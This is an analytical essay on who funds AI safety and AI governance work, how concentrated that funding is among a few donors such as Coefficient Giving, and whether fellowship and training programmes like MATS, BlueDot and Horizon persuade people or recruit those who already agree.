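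Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it would stop funding. Participants in the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures* named wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and "digital minds", or research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals, although another foundation agreed to fund the insect work through 2026. Lightcone also lost support. Habryka said Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety, which was still one of the donors' priorities, and that Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted the rationalist community.

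Moskovitz said that energy, attention and political influence run out sooner than money, and that he felt responsible for whatever his grants supported. In 2019, for example, he and Tuna funded a group that later backed San Francisco's controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. The grant was for unrelated work, but people in the city still blamed them. He couldn't get to know every grantee, and he had disliked the results of too many grants to keep trusting by default, so he preferred to pass up some good projects. He also refused to explain individual decisions, because critics would use the details against him.

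These are understandable reasons for a private person to stop giving. They are also good evidence for the critics, because a grantee could do excellent work on a subject the donor cared about and still lose its funding. The percentages in the announcement don't show how much grantees can depend on one donor, since a tiny part of a billionaire's giving can be nearly all the income of the people working in an area.

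In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course, saying it would again consider work on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. The second change suggests that it had been unwilling to consider some conservative policy work, so what the donors felt comfortable funding may have limited which think tanks could hire.

Several participants thought the field had brought this dependence on itself. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from building Lightspeed Grants, a system to help donors beyond Tallinn give money away. Someone else replied that Tallinn already wanted to give, so Open Philanthropy's money wouldn't have added an independent donor. Another participant regretted having argued against "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Another complaint was about how donors set the size of grants. A $200,000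 grant for a project that costs $200,000 leaves nothing to pay for finding other donors, whereas a growing company may spend a fifth or more of its costs on sales and marketing.

The most worrying comment for people starting their careers came from a participant who recalled the earlier push to train many more AI safety researchers and wondered whether there was enough money to employ them. A donor can fund a three-month fellowship fairly cheaply, but the jobs afterwards last for years, and many depend on the same donor.

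### Whether outsiders believe the results

Transformer also argues that AI safety researchers have lost some credibility by being insular. Transformer is a Coefficient grantee, so its publishing this suggests that at least some grantees feel free to criticise. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual academic venues. They told him that they were too busy, didn't know how to write such papers, or already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, defends the informal system as faster, since even a quick conference takes about three months to publish a paper.

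One remedy is the code of conduct that Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed in July 2026 in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. It is meant to make the field's claims easier for outsiders to check. The code has eight principles, a scoring scheme, and four levels of disclosure for results that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. Navaie doesn't claim that following it would show that an AI system is safe.

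Navaie tried out some of the ideas on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also harsh, because replications usually come after the paper they check. There was no sample from ordinary machine learning to show whether alignment research is unusual. The pilot supports asking for more outside checks, but it doesn't show that they are missing because of dependence on donors.

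The code is also a case where having few funders could help. Navaie expects researchers who adopt it alone to be at a disadvantage, because the extra checks take time and their rivals can skip them. A funder that paid for much of the field could require the checks from everyone at once.

Donors can damage a field's reputation more directly. In September 2022, two months before FTX failed, a critic using the pseudonym Sven Rone warned that attacks on Bankman-Fried, FTX or cryptocurrency could tarnish effective altruism because it relied on him so heavily. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, calls the warning prescient, and the damage affected many people who had never met Bankman-Fried.

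### A broader base

AI safety groups could depend less on donors by recruiting more members. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, argues that safety advocates spent years talking to officials and executives in private while neglecting the public. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress would listen to whichever organised groups turned up, and that these would be people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

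Members can also provide money, as they did for American environmentalism. That will take a while in AI governance, and a group with a broad base may still start with help from the old network, as Humans First did.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, opposes a mass movement. He thinks a campaign that tried to satisfy everyone would drop extinction risk before its other concerns and could waste the field's reputation for expertise. The Center for AI Safety encountered this danger early, when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him just over two weeks later, when clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the words. One bad hire doesn't prove Leicht right, but an organisation that depends on its credibility with officials has more to lose from such a clip than a protest group does.

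### More donors, the same few groups

AI company employees who care about safety will soon have fortunes to give away, which could make the field less dependent on a few donors. But Leicht warns in *The Flood* that only a few advocacy groups in Washington are ready to spend the money, and that they mostly share one view of tactics.

His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have created a federal version of the strictest state laws on advanced AI and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have overridden many state AI laws, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran adverts against Trahan, including one that ended with a candlelit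 vigil for dead children.

Leicht attributes this to two bets. The groups think that public concern is growing and that a later deal will therefore be better. They have also allied with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists to protect state laws, and most of these allies would never trade those laws for narrow rules on advanced AI. Leicht finds both bets reasonable but objects that nearly everyone has made them, so a politician who would accept a different bargain can expect an attack and has few safety groups to turn to. The groups that raise the most money also build the best connections, which makes it easier to raise more.

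He admits that he liked the draft, and that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. Unity also has advantages. If ten safety groups each demanded something different in exchange for giving up state laws, the industry could deal with whichever group demanded the least. Even so, his argument exposes a gap in the usual remedy of finding more donors. A hundred new donors won't make the field much more varied if they all give to the same three or four organisations, and it takes time to found new ones with experienced staff.

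### What a committed donor can do

The best defence of a single large donor is that it can act before anyone else agrees. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2015, when a committee of ordinary foundations would probably have said no. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reports that its early grants are now old enough to show "material signs" of impact. That is the funder's own assessment, but the institutions it helped start exist, and policymakers wanted their staff when ChatGPT was released.

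A committed donor can also fund projects that sound ridiculous, while a committee tends to choose ones that every member can defend in public. One participant in the 2024 discussion credited effective altruism's comfort with strange ideas for most of its valuable work on animals, such as getting farms to stun shrimp before slaughter. A single careful donor may also be better at avoiding projects that do harm. Another participant recalled that FTX had spent heavily on projects that looked bad and hurt the reputation of everyone around them, and doubted that a field with many independent funders could prevent this.

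The 2024 withdrawals weaken the argument about unpopular work. The donors who had been willing to fund shrimp welfare were publicly associated with it, and they eventually tired of answering for it. Moskovitz wanted more funders to share the criticism as well as the cost. He said his power came from the lack of alternatives, and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

The argument about acting early is stronger, but it applies best to a field that nobody else will fund, and AI safety is no longer in that position. A funder can also act early without exposing grantees to the risk of a sudden exit. One commenter asked how much time Good Ventures was giving the groups it would stop funding, and said a responsible funder wouldn't withdraw too quickly. Longer commitments, such as Open Philanthropy's five-year first grant to CSET, would protect people's jobs even if no new donor appeared.

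## How concentrated the funding is

Someone who complains that AI governance depends on too few donors could mean that

- one donor gives most of the field's money,
- one donor covers most of a particular organisation's budget,
- one donor pays for most of the entry-level posts, or
- only a few people decide which grants to make, whoever's money it is.

A field's funding can be concentrated even when an organization's funding or the choice of grants is not. A think tank with fifty donors can survive losing one of them even if a single donor dominates the field, and a field's only donor could let a hundred strangers choose the grants. The figures are best for the field's total funding and worst for entry-level posts.

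### The field's money

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which works just as well for donors. The index is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of the money. It equals 1 if one donor gives everything and 0.1 if ten donors give equal amounts. Because the shares are squared, the largest donors account for most of the result. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal donors that would produce the same value.

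If four donors give 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a field's money, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.42. The effective number of donors is 1 divided by the index, or about 2.4, so the field is about as concentrated as one with two or three equal donors.

The best recent figures on AI safety funding are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a platform where donors fund public proposals, and it maintains the bulletin mainly for people looking for grants. Many of the numbers are Manifund's best guesses.

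| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share | 2026, expected ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
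| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |

For 2025 the index is 0.54, equivalent to about 1.8 funders of equal size. Coefficient's share alone contributes 0.52 of the 0.54. For 2026 the index falls to 0.33, or about 3.0 equal funders. Coefficient has more than doubled its giving, but the other funders' combined giving has grown faster, from $157 million to $852 million.

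The improvement is uncertain, though, because the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI grants. Without that money, the effective number for 2026 is 2.4. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview instead of $200 million, which would raise the number to 3.3.

The 2025 result depends less on which funding figure is used. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Using the lower figure of $351 million for 2025 raises the effective number only from 1.8 to 2.0.

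The bulletin's table leaves out government money and the AI companies' own safety research, and Manifund couldn't count grants that funders keep private. If Manifund missed another $200 million in 2025, all from small donors, the effective number of funders would rise to about 3.4, and Coefficient would still have given more than half of the total. The larger gap is that the bulletin covers only AI safety, so it omits most foundations that fund work on bias, privacy and accountability. Coefficient's share of funding for AI governance, broadly defined, must be smaller than 72%, but it's hard to say how much smaller.

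The table lists grantmakers, and one person's money can reach the field through several of them. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a similar scheme run by Oliver Habryka. Counting these sums with Coefficient's money lowers the effective number for 2026 slightly, to 2.9.

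Manifund's database of grants, Trace, listed more than 800 funders by November, but nearly all of them are too small to affect the index. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels for what each grant was for, and that some of the totals are guesses.

### One organisation's budget

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, is the clearest case of dependence. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy funded it "almost entirely", with $55 million for the launch and $42 million in 2021. The donors' records put the total at $101.9 million, slightly more than Politico's $97 million. In addition to the launch grant, Good Ventures lists $8 million in January 2021, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* page lists $38.9 million that August.

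CSET has other donors. *CSET receives 42 million grant set to self fund through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, names the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network. In October 2024, the Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $275,000 for a year. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $14.6 million a year over 2019 to 2025, so Hewlett's gift was about 2% of that, and CSET could lose it and carry on much as before.

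RAND is much larger and has other sources of income. Politico counted $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in spring 2023, with $5.5 million in April for emerging technology and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's own page lists the biosecurity gift as $14 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* lists another $10.5 million in October. Jason Matheny, formerly of CSET and by then head of RAND, could spend all of it at his discretion.

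The tax filings in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show $50 million in grants to RAND between 2020 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $39.3 million, or 79%. RAND is less dependent than CSET, even though that share is nearly as high, because the filings cover only grants and RAND earns most of its income from research contracts, mainly with the US government. The 2023 gifts come to less than a tenth of its budget, which is several hundred million dollars a year.

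The donors' share of RAND's whole budget is a poor measure of how much its AI policy staff depend on them. According to Good Ventures, Matheny used the April gift to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. If the donors left, the training programme might be in trouble even though RAND as a whole would be fine.

Horizon at first depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.9 million for the 2022 class of fellows and the offices that hosted them, and Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. The two largest gifts that Grantable lists for 2024 are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts, and the filings name the manager instead of the donor.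 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do some of their giving through such accounts, according to Forbes India, so the money may be theirs or someone else's. When Politico asked Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot what share came from Open Philanthropy, he didn't answer.

A long list of supporters can also make funding look less concentrated than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement from a safety research nonprofit, names five principal supporters for 2025. They include Coefficient and CSET, which has itself been funded mainly by Coefficient. A third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended about $0.9 million, or 3% of the total.

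### Entry-level posts

There doesn't seem to be a good count of entry-level posts by funder. Horizon places 20 to 25 fellows a year and TechCongress took 16 in 2026, so Horizon provides about six in ten of the places on those two programmes. This share excludes the older AAAS fellowships and ordinary junior jobs at think tanks, and it doesn't account for who paid for a fellow's earlier training.

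Small grants to individuals are easier to track. For years, people who wanted a few months' pay while they moved into the field could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled money from many donors in the effective altruism movement. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, then 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and hadn't published any grants by November.

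BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes many of these career grants. Manifund reports that by 1 November BlueDot had made 95 grants to people changing careers, averaging about $59,000, and 1,181 smaller ones. In September Coefficient transferred its career grant programme to BlueDot, along with money to support it. Coefficient had already given BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot says it has raised $71 million in total. Applicants therefore deal with a different organisation, but their grants may well come from the same fortune as before.

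This funding supports a small workforce. At $250,000 a year per full-time worker, including overheads, the $566 million in the 2025 table would employ about 2,300 people. The true number is probably lower because many grants cover several years and some of the money buys computing power. The estimate excludes safety staff at AI companies and anyone paid by a government.

### Who decides

The funders in Manifund's table have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, including operations and communications, and 75 of them are at Coefficient. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for a mathematicians' safety institute twelve days after the first conversation.

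More donors won't necessarily mean more people deciding where the money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years. According to the post, most of that money depends on a "tiny number" of advisers who can find and check projects. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, but if the post is right, newly wealthy donors will often ask the same people where to give.

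The Survival and Flourishing Fund was built to spread decisions more widely. In its 2024 and 2025 rounds all the money came from Jaan Tallinn, but outside "recommenders" did most of the choosing. The method, described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), works like this:

1. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant organisation. The first $100,000 might be very valuable and the next $400,000 less so.
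2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
3. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders themselves, by judging how valuable it would be to let each of them direct more of his money.
4. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money and works out the grants.
5. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

One benefit is that an organisation doesn't need to persuade every recommender. In 2025 Encode AI, which later helped organise the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, got a recommendation of $516,000. The three recommenders on the Freedom Track recommended $504,000 of this, and the six on the Main Track recommended $12,000. A committee deciding by majority vote might have given it nothing.

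The process also brought in people from outside the usual network. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, who mapped the research on AI ethics and AI safety, sat on the Fairness Track. But that track's three recommenders directed only $1.8 million of the $34.3 million, while the Freedom Track's three directed $14 million. Tallinn may have trusted the Fairness Track less, or its members may have thought less of the applications, but we can't determine which from the published totals.

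The recommenders are also a fairly small group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six people, three of whom served again the next year. One of those three, Zvi Mowshowitz, is now also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, as are two other people who have been recommenders for Tallinn. A second, larger group of about 40 people can each approve fast grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Getting one of these grants guarantees that the recommenders will consider the recipient's application in the next round.

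The fund has also tried to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn. More than a quarter of the 2025 money consisted of matching pledges, which he pays only if other donors give. For example, the fund recommended $756,000 for GovAI, but GovAI had to raise outside money to claim $696,000 of that.

In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn, the fund's only donor the year before, and supplied 46% of the main round. The fund had been a way for organisations that already relied on Coefficient to get money from someone other than Moskovitz, but now its money comes partly from him too. The funders also have the final say over grants. In October the fund withdrew a recommendation to one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable, and said that its funders wouldn't pay the rest of the money.

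### The new money

Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025. The couple's giving may therefore no longer go mainly to global health. Coefficient committed $352 million in August. The $160 million for Resolution, the alignment research nonprofit, is more than Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave together in 2025.

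Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind on 9 September to try to create more organisations that can use such sums. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more to expand one. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and calls for "philanthropic founders" to build equivalents for AI. Coefficient is also hiring talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals.

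The project addresses Anton Leicht's complaint that new donors will find only a few groups ready to take their money. Coefficient Giving similarly says that organisations need time to hire and plan before a wave of new giving arrives. But each of these groups will start with one main funder. Later donors will also choose from organisations that Coefficient picked, which could influence where their money goes even if they never ask for its advice.

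Much of the new money would come from AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Mowshowitz expects employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic to have a lot to give as they become able to sell their shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. It said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes protection against biological and cyber attacks as well as model safety. AI safety groups have no way to apply to the foundation for funding.

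Donations from people made rich by Anthropic could diversify the funding, but how much depends on whether we count the donors separately. Suppose fifty employees each give $20 million a year, adding $1 billion to the funding in the 2026 table. The effective number of funders rises from 3.0 to about 7 if we count them separately, but only to 3.8 if we count them as one donor.

Whether fifty donors who work at Anthropic should count as fifty sources of funding or one depends on the risk being considered. They protect grantees against one donor's change of mind, because they are unlikely to all lose interest in a cause such as shrimp welfare, or fall out with a grantee such as Oliver Habryka, at the same time. They offer much less protection against a collapse in Anthropic's shares, which would shrink all fifty fortunes together, roughly as FTX's grants vanished with the company. They might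 also all be reluctant to fund work that hurts Anthropic, so for a think tank that wants to argue for breaking up the big AI companies, they may be no better than one donor. If all fifty follow Longview's recommendations, they are close to being a single donor.

Money from elsewhere is growing, but more slowly:

- **Other philanthropists.** The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses any from major AI companies or their employees. It expects to move about $100 million in 2026. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years.
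- **Foundations outside effective altruism.** Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, fund, gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. The Packard Foundation gave Horizon $75,000 in 2024.
- **Governments.** Britain's AI Security Institute runs a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. It pools money from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so even this isn't purely public. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million through a joint programme called AI Forge.

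Donors may never pay some of these sums. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund finds no sign of the money, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

Small donors probably won't make the funding less concentrated soon either. Astral Codex Ten said in September that billionaires already cover most of the obvious causes, and suggested that small gifts would do more for political candidates and partisan groups, some of which can't take institutional money.

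### Is it a lot of money?

The 2025 federal lobbying spending that Transformer reported for four AI companies (Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI) totalled $48.5 million. The grants in Manifund's table for that year are nearly twelve times as large, but this doesn't settle whether donors outspend the industry, as some people think, because the two totals measure different things. Much of the grant money pays for technical research, and a company's registered lobbying leaves out its advertising, gifts to think tanks and election spending. A fair comparison would need the part of the grants that goes towards influencing policy, which Manifund's totals don't separate.

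Tuna told Forbes India that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable, and the grants are tiny by comparison. The 2025 grants also come to only about half of 1% of the more than $100 billion that American universities spend each year on research in all subjects.

University researchers depend much less on one donor than the field's own figures suggest. A computer scientist who loses a grant from Coefficient can apply to the National Science Foundation, AI Forge or Schmidt Sciences, and usually still has a university salary in the meantime. A young policy researcher at CSET has no such salary, and Coefficient also funds many of the other places where she might apply.

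## Whether programmes change people's views or recruit those who already agree

Suppose Hannah arrives in Washington convinced that AI could kill everyone. Her student group may have persuaded her, or she may have joined because she was already worried. The second case would be a selection effect, a difference between a programme's alumni and other people that predates the programme. She may also have noticed that some funders and employers like applicants who worry about extinction, and learned to talk as they do. That career incentive could shape what she says even if she had private doubts.

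Critics could object to a course's persuasiveness, to who applies, or to career incentives, but the remedies differ. A more balanced reading list might make a course less persuasive, but it would do little to change who applies or the incentives they face. If career incentives are the problem, the field needs employers and funders with other views.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The simplest test of persuasion is to ask people the same questions before and after an event or course. Kestin and Soares did this at Harvard in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and a course could easily do the same on its first and last days. It would still need a comparison group, because opinions about AI also change outside the classroom. A course that ran in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation was widely reported, might have seemed very persuasive regardless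 of what it taught.

Applicants who narrowly missed out would make a good comparison group. If a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 80, the people who scored 79 and 81 are probably very similar. If the two groups' views or careers differ two years later, the fellowship is the most likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. One weakness is that someone who narrowly misses one fellowship may well get into another, which would make the first look less influential than it is.

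The effect of career incentives is harder to isolate. Researchers could compare what fellows say anonymously with what they say under their own names, or check whether people who leave the field keep the views they held while working in it. But some people leave because they have changed their minds, so researchers would need to survey them both before and after they leave.

Programmes have published almost none of this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, covers 17 of them, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and Horizon. None had published a comparison group of any kind, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Yet they all turn away most applicants, score them and keep their contact details, so they already have most of what a comparison needs. (ML4Good, a training programme outside the audit, responded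 by publishing its own assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.)

The programmes mostly report jobs and publications as outcomes. Even a rigorous study of those wouldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind about extinction risk.

There is also little data on how people entered the field. Chris Clay collected more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and asked in January 2024 for someone to work out what proportion would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. As far as Thomas-Walters can tell, nobody has done this.

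### Student groups

University groups probably have the most opportunity to change people's views, because anyone can attend a meeting and many first-year students haven't thought much about the subject.

The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, a hostile investigation in a student magazine, reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism pays recent graduates to work as campus organisers. It quotes a job listing that asks for an "intuitive grasp" of how to build rapport with 18-year-olds and a sense of which framings might attract the most people. This is decent evidence that the organisers try to persuade students. But the article gives no figures for how many students changed their minds, and someone who went to one meeting, disagreed and never came back wouldn't appear in it. The article also argues that job offers change what Harvard students say in public,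 even if not what they believe.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, told Politico that it was smart to reach students early because their views "get locked in place for a long time". He may be right, but testing the claim would require following students for years after they graduate.

Funders haven't waited for that kind of evidence. Kairos, a nonprofit whose programmes include support for campus AI safety groups, recently raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people, according to Thomas-Walters.

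Even good evidence that fellowships recruit people who already agree wouldn't rule out that the wider network had persuaded them earlier. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* describes advertising the MATS research fellowship to AI safety student groups in particular. One of these groups might persuade a student at 19, and if she joined MATS at 23, a survey of new fellows would count her as someone who agreed before she came.

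### Courses and careers advice

BlueDot Impact has some of the best before-and-after figures, though they cover careers, not opinions. Its 2022 course on AI alignment wasn't very selective, accepting 342 of 450 applicants, according to *2022 AI alignment course*. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 18 of those accepted were already working on AI safety. By 2024 the number had risen to 123, more than a third of the class. BlueDot made these counts itself from CVs, online profiles and a survey of alumni.

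BlueDot credits the course with only about 20 of the 105 extra people. It thinks the other 85 were already on their way and that the course helped them along. So on BlueDot's own estimate, selection explains roughly four-fifths of the increase. At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. That would be cheap if the figure of 20 is right, but it relies partly on what participants said about themselves.

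Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they're already interested, "so you'll never know the counterfactual". "Never" seems too strong, since BlueDot could have looked up what the 108 people it turned down in 2022 went on to do. BlueDot has more recently claimed that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters criticises BlueDot for not defining these roles or explaining how it counted them.

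BlueDot Impact wants to influence people's motivation. Its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* says it runs the course because it wants more people with "the motivation, skills and context" to work on the world's most important problems, and that it tracks proxies because the real effect is slow and hard to measure. Before its current 25-hour governance course, BlueDot recommends taking another 25-hour course on the incentives and risks of building AGI and how to contribute. Someone who mainly wants to learn about regulation is therefore strongly encouraged to think about AGI first. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* says staff will help graduates of that course choose a fellowship and get into it.

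Careers advice combines information and persuasion in a similar way. 80,000 Hours also has a podcast, and after the November 2026 midterms its host, Wiblin, made a detailed case for Congress to act. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* lists measures that might win large majorities, such as whistleblower protection for AI staff and mandatory incident reporting. Some listeners may come for careers advice and end up supporting a political programme too, while others may listen because they already support one.

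80,000 Hours reports 15 headhunting cases in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Thomas-Walters found no other organisation that came close to checking what employers would otherwise have done. Such checks matter because a programme can help one person into a job that an equally good candidate would have taken, in which case the field gains nobody. The programme might still have changed the views an office hears if the two candidates disagreed.

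### Research fellowships

MATS has become much harder to get into since summer 2022, when it accepted a third of its applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers. That programme includes policy and technical governance as well as laboratory-style research.

MATS also has unusually direct evidence on applicants' views. Its 2026 form asked people to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS decides on offers using mentors' ranked lists. Of the applicants in the top fifth of scores, 15.1% made it onto at least one list, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the programme cares whether applicants work on AI safety "for the right reasons". It recommends keeping the question as a low-effort screen,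 and mentions a memo in which Chris Ackerman argues for filtering more aggressively.

The fourfold gap doesn't prove that mentors rejected applicants for their opinions. At the second stage, the scoring formula for the empirical research track counts research, technical and soft skills, but not the risk ranking. Applicants who have done more relevant research will probably also know which ranking people in the field expect.

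MATS's own numbers cast doubt on its view that most of the sorting happens before mentors see the applications. An applicant whom a mentor ranked has a better risk score than one whom nobody ranked about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Among applicants who reached the final stage of the empirical track, the figure is still 61%, so most of the advantage remains.

The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, predicted the mentors' choices only slightly better than a coin toss. This is some evidence that people don't need to collect the network's credentials to get in. Still, MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 applicants, about a quarter of the pool, had applied before.

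Evidence from alumni also suggests that programmes select people who are already committed. In an earlier MATS survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this keen would often have entered the field anyway. In the same evidence, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim and only 46% of alumni answered.

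A 2025 survey asked MATS alumni what had made the difference. MATS reports that of 123 respondents, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Alumni chose whether to respond, so the successful ones are probably over-represented. Still, the answers fit career incentives quite well, because a fellow who annoys people might lose CV benefits, contacts and references. MATS's list of answers doesn't include a change of opinion about AI, so the survey doesn't show how common that was.

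Alumni's later careers offer limited evidence. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, the programme's 2024 report, mentions three alumni working at least partly on making AI more capable, two of them on training models at Anthropic. This shows that alumni don't all draw the same conclusion from their training, although many people at Anthropic would say they work there because they worry about AI.

GovAI's fellowships, which are closer to policy, weren't in the audit, and GovAI doesn't seem to publish comparable outcomes.

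### The argument over a better study

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the people MATS and similar programmes narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. Selection seems noisy enough for this comparison to work. MATS (2026) found that application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. In another exercise, a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who had done best had initially looked "somewhat above average" and "below average".

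Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to speed up the careers of strong candidates, many of whom would eventually reach the same point without it. He also resisted another commenter's suggestion that MATS admit one cohort by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and because he thinks there may be only a few years left before AGI. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design wouldn't need a lottery, since MATS already has the old scores and much of the career information is on LinkedIn.

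A better objection is that a few exceptional fellows may produce most of a programme's results, and a comparison of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are the most likely to succeed without help. Borderline fellows may also be more informative than exceptional ones about whether fellowships change beliefs, because a congressional office can hear from them just as easily. But a study would have to ask them about their views, which LinkedIn profiles don't show.

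Each cohort is small, so several programmes would need to pool their data. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. The main funder may therefore know much more about this than its critics do.

### Does Horizon select for belief?

Horizon matters more than MATS for the claim that donors are filling Washington with people who fear extinction. The strongest evidence that Horizon selected for such people is an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022, while the fellowship was getting started. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that, according to the document, the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" and in technology's long-term effects, but also valued "ideological diversity" and didn't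 expect applicants to share any particular worldview. By the time Politico looked in 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this language.

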